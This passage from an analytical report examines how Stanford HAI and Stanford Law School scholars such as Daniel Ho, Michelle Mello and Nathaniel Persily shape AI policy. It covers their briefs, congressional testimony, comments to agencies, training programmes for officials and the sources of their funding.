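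The researchers found that 45% of brokers posted no figures on their own websites. Stanford HAI's accompanying news article, *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026), mistakenly says that these brokers submitted no figures to the state privacy agency. The researchers did not rely on the agency's data, because the agency had replaced missing entries with zeros.

HAI and RegLab shared the research and publication of Stanford Law School's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*. The brief lists HAI as the publisher but names both organizations in its suggested citation. Jennifer King worked for HAI, while Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and Apoorva Panidapu, a Stanford undergraduate, had positions at RegLab. Of the four publications, this brief and the January 2025 white paper can most reasonably be called joint work.

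### More recent briefs

Two briefs from autumn 2026 continue RegLab's work on government. In September, Ho and three co-authors described using language models to find discriminatory provisions in local law, extending STARA's approach to another kind of legal cleanup. In November, Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Ho published a blueprint for evaluating AI tools in high-stakes public services. RegLab had agreed in September to serve as the independent evaluator of AskCA, an AI assistant that helps Californians find state and local services. RegLab says it "collaborated with" HAI on the November brief but doesn't specify who did what.

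Ho also joins projects that involve many more people from HAI. He co-wrote a July 2026 issue brief on governing world models, which are AI systems that represent physical space. According to Stanford HAI, his eight co-authors included Li, Wald and several members of HAI's policy staff.

### Persily's work outside HAI

Nathaniel Persily also writes about AI policy, but most of his work has appeared elsewhere, including through Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. He co-chairs the American Political Science Association's task force on AI, whose Cambridge University Press book, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, is dated 2027. He has also taught a course on governing AI with HAI's Rob Reich.

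The exception is *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), a collection of a dozen essays on AI and American democracy. HAI's Digital Economy Lab launched it at an event with more than 300 guests. Persily edited it with three people who had HAI roles: Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, Alex Pentland, an HAI fellow, and Condoleezza Rice, a member of HAI's advisory council. It is a collaboration between a law professor and HAI, but neither LST nor the law school appears to have been a partner.

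Stanford University's biography of Persily mentions the collection but no HAI policy brief. He may have written one, since a biography isn't a complete list of publications, but briefs for HAI are clearly not a major part of his work.

### How many HAI publications have a law professor as an author?

In the 2024–25 academic year, HAI published nine policy briefs, two issue briefs and two white papers, 13 in all. At least three had a named author who was then a professor at Stanford Law School. This count excludes publications whose only law school authors were students or research fellows, as well as HAI's responses to government requests for information.

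Ho is the law professor on all three publications, which are the January 2025 white paper and the June 2025 briefs on statutory search and AI failures. Stanford HAI lists six authors for the other issue brief, on academia's role in public sector AI, and none was a Stanford law professor. HAI's annual report names only some of the remaining eight policy briefs and one white paper and doesn't give their authors, so three is a minimum. Other law professors, such as Nyarko, could have written some of the rest.

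## Testimony, comments and training for government

HAI lists testimony by law professors with its policy briefs and white papers, but the professors usually tell legislators that they speak only for themselves. Written comments to government agencies represent the views of the people or groups who submit them. HAI acts most clearly as an institution when it trains officials, because it chooses the subjects and the teachers.

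### What Ho told legislators

Ho testified about AI at least three times between May 2023 and February 2024. The first hearing, before a US Senate committee, was about the government's own use of AI. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho, 2023), he argued that federal agencies could gain a lot from AI but lacked the staff to build, buy or regulate it well.

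Ho's main success story was the Social Security Administration, whose judges can hear more than half a million disability appeals a year. In one pilot, the agency used AI to group similar cases so that staff could learn one complicated area of law at a time. The agency reported that cases took 12% less time and that appeals judges sent 7.5% fewer back to attorneys. Ho didn't mention a comparison group, so other changes at the agency may explain part of the improvement.

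His evidence of failure was mostly about people. Less than 2% of new AI PhDs went to work in government. One Stanford PhD student gave up on an agency and returned to industry because its software was decades old and it lacked advanced chips. Ho made four recommendations:

- Give chief AI officers the authority to lead AI work in their agencies.
- Create new routes into government for technical experts, and give them work that uses their skills.
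- Let agencies buy AI in smaller modules, and train the staff who will use it as well as those who sign the contracts.
- Invest in data and computing, including the NAIRR.

By the time Ho spoke to a House subcommittee in December 2023, President Biden had signed his executive order on AI, and the White House budget office (OMB) had published a draft of its follow-up memo. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Ho, 2023), he supported both but warned that agencies would need money and expertise to meet the order's roughly 150 requirements. He repeated his advice on leadership and talent, and asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which he said would authorize about $400 million a year for six years. That total of $2.4 billion is less than the $4 billion Amazon had invested in a single company.

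The other three recommendations were new, and easier to disagree with.

Ho wanted a mandatory system for reporting harm from AI, like those for cybersecurity and medical devices. He opposed licensing for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He argued that limiting their development to a few well-equipped companies, as some people wanted, would impede safety research, and that a badly designed license would concentrate power and leave the government knowing even less than industry.

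This is a good argument against a license that only a few companies could get, but a weaker one against a license open to any developer who meets a safety standard. Ho's preference for reporting also depends on which harms matter most. He described help with bioweapons as one of the "more speculative" risks, and gave wrongful loan denials and faulty self-driving cars as examples of real ones. A government can learn from reports of bad loan decisions and change the rules, but it would be much less willing to wait for the first report of a catastrophe before acting.

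Finally, Ho asked for safeguards that vary with the risk. The draft memo proposed letting people opt out of AI and have a human review their case instead. Ho pointed out that the Postal Service uses AI to read handwritten ZIP codes and would have to hire thousands of people if everyone could opt out. He added that human decisions are not a safe default, since 44% of food assistance denials are inaccurate. The postal example shows that a single rule for all AI would be too broad. The food assistance figure is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that software would make fewer mistakes or that applicants wouldn't need a person to correct them.

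In February 2024 Ho presented a shorter version of this program to the California Senate. According to HAI's summary in *Daniel E. Ho's Testimony Before the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee* (2024), he urged the state to bring technical talent into public service, widen access to computing and data, and deal with the government's lack of information about AI risks.

### What became of the recommendations

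The recommendation on chief AI officers was the most successful, since nearly all the largest agencies appointed one under Biden's order. The testimony probably wasn't the reason, because the federal AI advisory committee, on which Ho sat, had already recommended the same thing in its first annual report. That committee advised the White House, which wrote the order, so Ho is more likely to have influenced the order through the committee than through the Senate hearing.

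The computing recommendation has partly succeeded. The NAIRR now exists, but the latest House version of the CREATE AI Act, as introduced, would not give it the $400 million a year that Ho described. Ho was still arguing for a harm-reporting system in HAI's June 2025 issue brief, a year and a half after he asked Congress for one.

In 2025 California adopted two measures that resemble Ho's advice from February 2024. SB 53, the state's first major law on the most capable AI models, imposes transparency requirements on their developers. According to a copy of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 SJUD Analysis*, the bill also set up a consortium for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium was asked only to design the cluster, much as the federal task force had designed the NAIRR. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and the resemblance alone is weak evidence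 that legislators were following Ho.

### Whose views?

Ho says in all three of his written statements that he is giving his own views. In the two to Congress, he adds that these are not the views of any institution, agency or advisory committee he belongs to. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' witness list for the May hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), lists him only as a professor at Stanford Law School.

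Stanford's own organizations have been less careful. HAI lists the statements as policy publications, with Ho as the author. Stanford HAI's *Policy* attributes the Senate appearance to "HAI Senior Fellow Daniel E. Ho", although he was an associate director at the time. The law school introduced the California statement as testimony by "Stanford Law's Dan Ho" (Stanford Law School, 2024). It presented the House testimony as advice from RegLab in *Policy Experts from SLS’s RegLab Provide Input to Congress and OMB* (Stanford Law School).

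The House statement has therefore appeared as an HAI publication, as RegLab's advice and as one professor's opinion. Only the last description matches what Ho told Congress. HAI doesn't hide who wrote the statement, but someone browsing its publications could easily conclude that the institute opposes licensing AI models.

Ho thanked ten people for comments and conversations about the House statement, including HAI staff members Russell Wald, Daniel Zhang and Caroline Meinhardt.

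### Mello on health care

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy and an HAI faculty affiliate, has testified twice about AI in medicine. She also helps evaluate AI tools for Stanford's hospitals. Data scientists there test each tool for bias and usefulness, and ethicists interview patients, clinicians and developers about their concerns.

In *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools* (2024), Mello told the Senate Finance Committee that most health care organizations lacked a robust process for reviewing AI. She also thought that regulators focused too much on the algorithm and too little on the people using it. For example, language models draft doctors' notes, and developers trust busy doctors to catch the errors. Health insurers had a similar problem. In one case, human reviewers officially decided whether to cover older patients' care after a hospital stay,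 but had little freedom to overrule an algorithm.

Mello asked Congress to require hospitals to vet their AI tools and developers to disclose how the tools perform. She also wanted it to fund a network of laboratories to help hospitals that couldn't vet them alone. She advised against putting detailed technical standards into legislation because nobody knew what the best standards would be two years later.

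By September 2025 her emphasis had changed. In *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption* (Mello, 2025), she told a House subcommittee that the main problem was hospitals' slow adoption of AI, and that a lack of trust was a major cause. She kept the requirements for hospitals and developers, but now presented them as a way to build that trust. She no longer called for the network of laboratories. Her other requests were for independent research, better Medicare and Medicaid payments for using and monitoring AI, and an update to the 1970s law that governs the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medical devices.

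Mello had strong evidence of distrust. In one survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI. It is less clear that distrust explains slow adoption, since Mello also noted that many tools save hospitals no money and are expensive to monitor. If cost is the bigger obstacle, mandatory vetting could make small hospitals even slower to adopt AI unless the payments rise too.

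Mello told the House that she was there in a personal capacity, but her Senate statement has no such disclaimer. HAI lists both statements among its publications. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, where Mello also holds a post, lists the Senate statement too, as *Michelle Mello Testimony Before U.S. Senate Finance Committee* (Mello, 2024). The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's memo, *Subcommittee on Health Hearing on September 3, 2025* (2025), lists her law school and medical school posts but leaves out HAI.

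### Persily and Keller on social media

Nathaniel Persily testified about social media in 2021 and 2022. In both statements, he listed the law school and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, but not HAI, as affiliations "for identification purposes only" and said he was appearing in a personal capacity.

In *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily* (2021), Persily argued that platforms such as Facebook know far more about online harm than anyone outside the companies can check. In 2022, in testimony of the same title, he supported a bill that would make large platforms publish more data, protect researchers who collect public posts, and give approved researchers supervised access to other data. He told senators that most academic studies had found that people sought out harmful content more often than algorithms pushed it on them. Critics and platforms disagreed about this, and he thought only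 the platforms' data could settle it.

Daphne Keller, a Stanford colleague, testified at the same 2022 hearing and criticized parts of the bill. Persily agreed with most of her points but thought amendments could fix the problems. Their disagreement is a good reason for witnesses to speak as individuals, since Stanford would otherwise have had two positions on the same bill.

Keller is also the clearest link between LST and testimony. She appeared as LST's director of platform regulation at a later Senate hearing on Section 230, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The hearing was mainly about platforms, but another witness warned Congress not to let AI companies escape accountability in the same way.

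The table covers the seven appearances by Ho, Mello and Persily.

| Hearing | HAI post given for the witness | Says the views are personal | Stanford bodies that publicized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persily, US Senate, October 2021 | None | Yes | None known |
| Persily, US Senate, May 2022 | None | Yes | Cyber Policy Center |
| Ho, US Senate, May 2023 | Associate director | Yes | HAI, law school |
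| Ho, US House, December 2023 | Senior fellow | Yes | HAI, law school |
| Ho, California Senate, February 2024 | Senior fellow | Yes | HAI, law school |
| Mello, US Senate, February 2024 | Faculty affiliate | No | HAI, Freeman Spogli Institute |
| Mello, US House, September 2025 | Faculty affiliate | Yes | HAI |

### Comments to agencies

Ho helped draft two letters to OMB commenting on its 2023 draft memo, according to Stanford Law School. The first, dated November 30, supported the memo's aims but warned that its minimum requirements could burden uncontroversial uses of AI with red tape. Ho made the same argument to the House a week later. The second letter asked OMB to make open-source code the default when agencies develop or acquire software.

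These letters are better described as the work of a group of experts that Ho helped to organize, although the law school credited them to RegLab in its headline. Many of the signatories came from outside RegLab, including Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, and two former senior technology officials, Todd Park and DJ Patil. Kit Rodolfa of RegLab signed both letters, and Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, signed the second.

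In March 2025, HAI submitted a more institutional response to the Trump administration, which was preparing its AI Action Plan. The submission (Stanford HAI, 2025) recommended promoting open innovation, supporting science and basing AI policy on evidence. Its file name lists HAI, RegLab and the Center for Research on Foundation Models, a center within HAI. Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) attributes it more loosely to "Stanford scholars". The three groups also work together on the governance of foundation models.

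It would be hard to show that this submission had any effect, even if the final plan matched Stanford's advice. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, and many commenters must have made similar recommendations.

HAI again credits "Stanford scholars" for an October 2026 response to the FDA, but this time it lists 16 authors, including Mello and HAI's Caroline Meinhardt. The response covers the regulation of medical devices that use generative AI, a subject close to that of Mello's 2025 testimony. Unlike the testimony and the OMB letters, it is evidence that a law professor and a member of HAI's policy staff put their names to the same advice.

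### The California report

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most capable AI models, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Stanford HAI says its researchers contributed to the report as part of a joint working group. It doesn't name them, so its account alone doesn't show what law professors did.

HAI also describes the report as a reference point for the debates that "ultimately led to" SB 53. This is plausible because the governor had requested the report and later had to decide whether to sign the bill. But the bill had its own sponsors, and HAI has an interest in emphasizing the report's importance.

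In September 2026, after the law passed, HAI published recommendations to the California Department of Technology on carrying out the transparency rules. The recommendations are by Rob Reich, an HAI associate director who works on the ethics of technology, and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information, neither of whom is a Stanford law professor.

### Training officials

HAI's best-known training program is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, which brings senior congressional staff to Stanford for three days every August. It is open to staff from both parties and both chambers, and covers how AI works and how it affects health care, education, climate and democracy. Speakers over the years have included Fei-Fei Li, Condoleezza Rice and Amy Zegart, none of whom is a law professor. The fifth boot camp, in 2025, had 25 staffers and 43 faculty members and scholars.

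The law school's connection is clearer in California. HAI, RegLab and Stanford's economic policy institute ran a one-day boot camp for 44 staffers from the state's executive and legislative branches. This is a rare case of HAI and a law professor's lab running a program for government together, rather than one publishing the other's work.

HAI also teaches federal employees through a series developed with OMB and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Ho has taught officials who buy AI, as CalMatters reported in *If California government wants to use AI* (2024). Congress had passed a law requiring such training, which Ho praised in his Senate testimony, but he warned that procurement staff couldn't do the job alone. For other countries, HAI and the learning platform Apolitical offer a free online course, which 1,234 policymakers from 80 countries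 took in 2024–25.

In 2025, HAI's summer fellowship placed eight students in Washington, with hosts that included congressional offices and think tanks. One student drafted bills for Senator Todd Young and helped with comments on the AI Action Plan, on which HAI had also sent advice. The students gain experience and the offices gain technical help, but because HAI pays for the fellowships, an outside institute is funding some of the work of writing legislation.

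### Who pays for the work

Stanford HAI had an income of $36.2 million in its 2025 financial year:

| Source | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and other income | $30.3 million | 83.5% |
| Endowment payouts | $4.6 million | 12.8% |
| Sponsored research | $1.4 million | 3.7% |

The figures don't separate company gifts from those of individuals and foundations. HAI reported that its industry programs secured $22 million for research projects and collaborations in the 2024–25 academic year. Companies may pay these commitments over several years, so the total can't be treated as a share of that year's income, but it suggests that industry is a major source of money. HAI also runs courses for executives, including programs in Abu Dhabi and Singapore for clients of Accenture, a consulting firm in HAI's affiliate program.

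LST charges companies $100,000 a year to become affiliates, according to Stanford Law School. Law firms pay $32,500 a year or $75,000 for three years. LST doesn't list the number of sponsors with these prices, but it would need about 300 companies to match HAI's income from gifts.

Sponsors are more likely to influence which subjects researchers choose than to dictate their findings. At LST's annual meeting with its sponsors, for example, a company could encourage work on one problem and show no interest in another. HAI is also in a delicate position because it advises governments on rules for an industry that helps fund it.

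Ho's recommendations show no clear bias toward that industry. Opposing licenses would suit companies that release their models openly, but could hurt large companies that expected to get a license and keep competitors out. Mandatory reporting would burden both. His statements to Congress list his university posts but not HAI's donors, so a legislator who wanted to consider the funding would have to look it up. HAI's accounts would be more useful for this if they listed company gifts separately.
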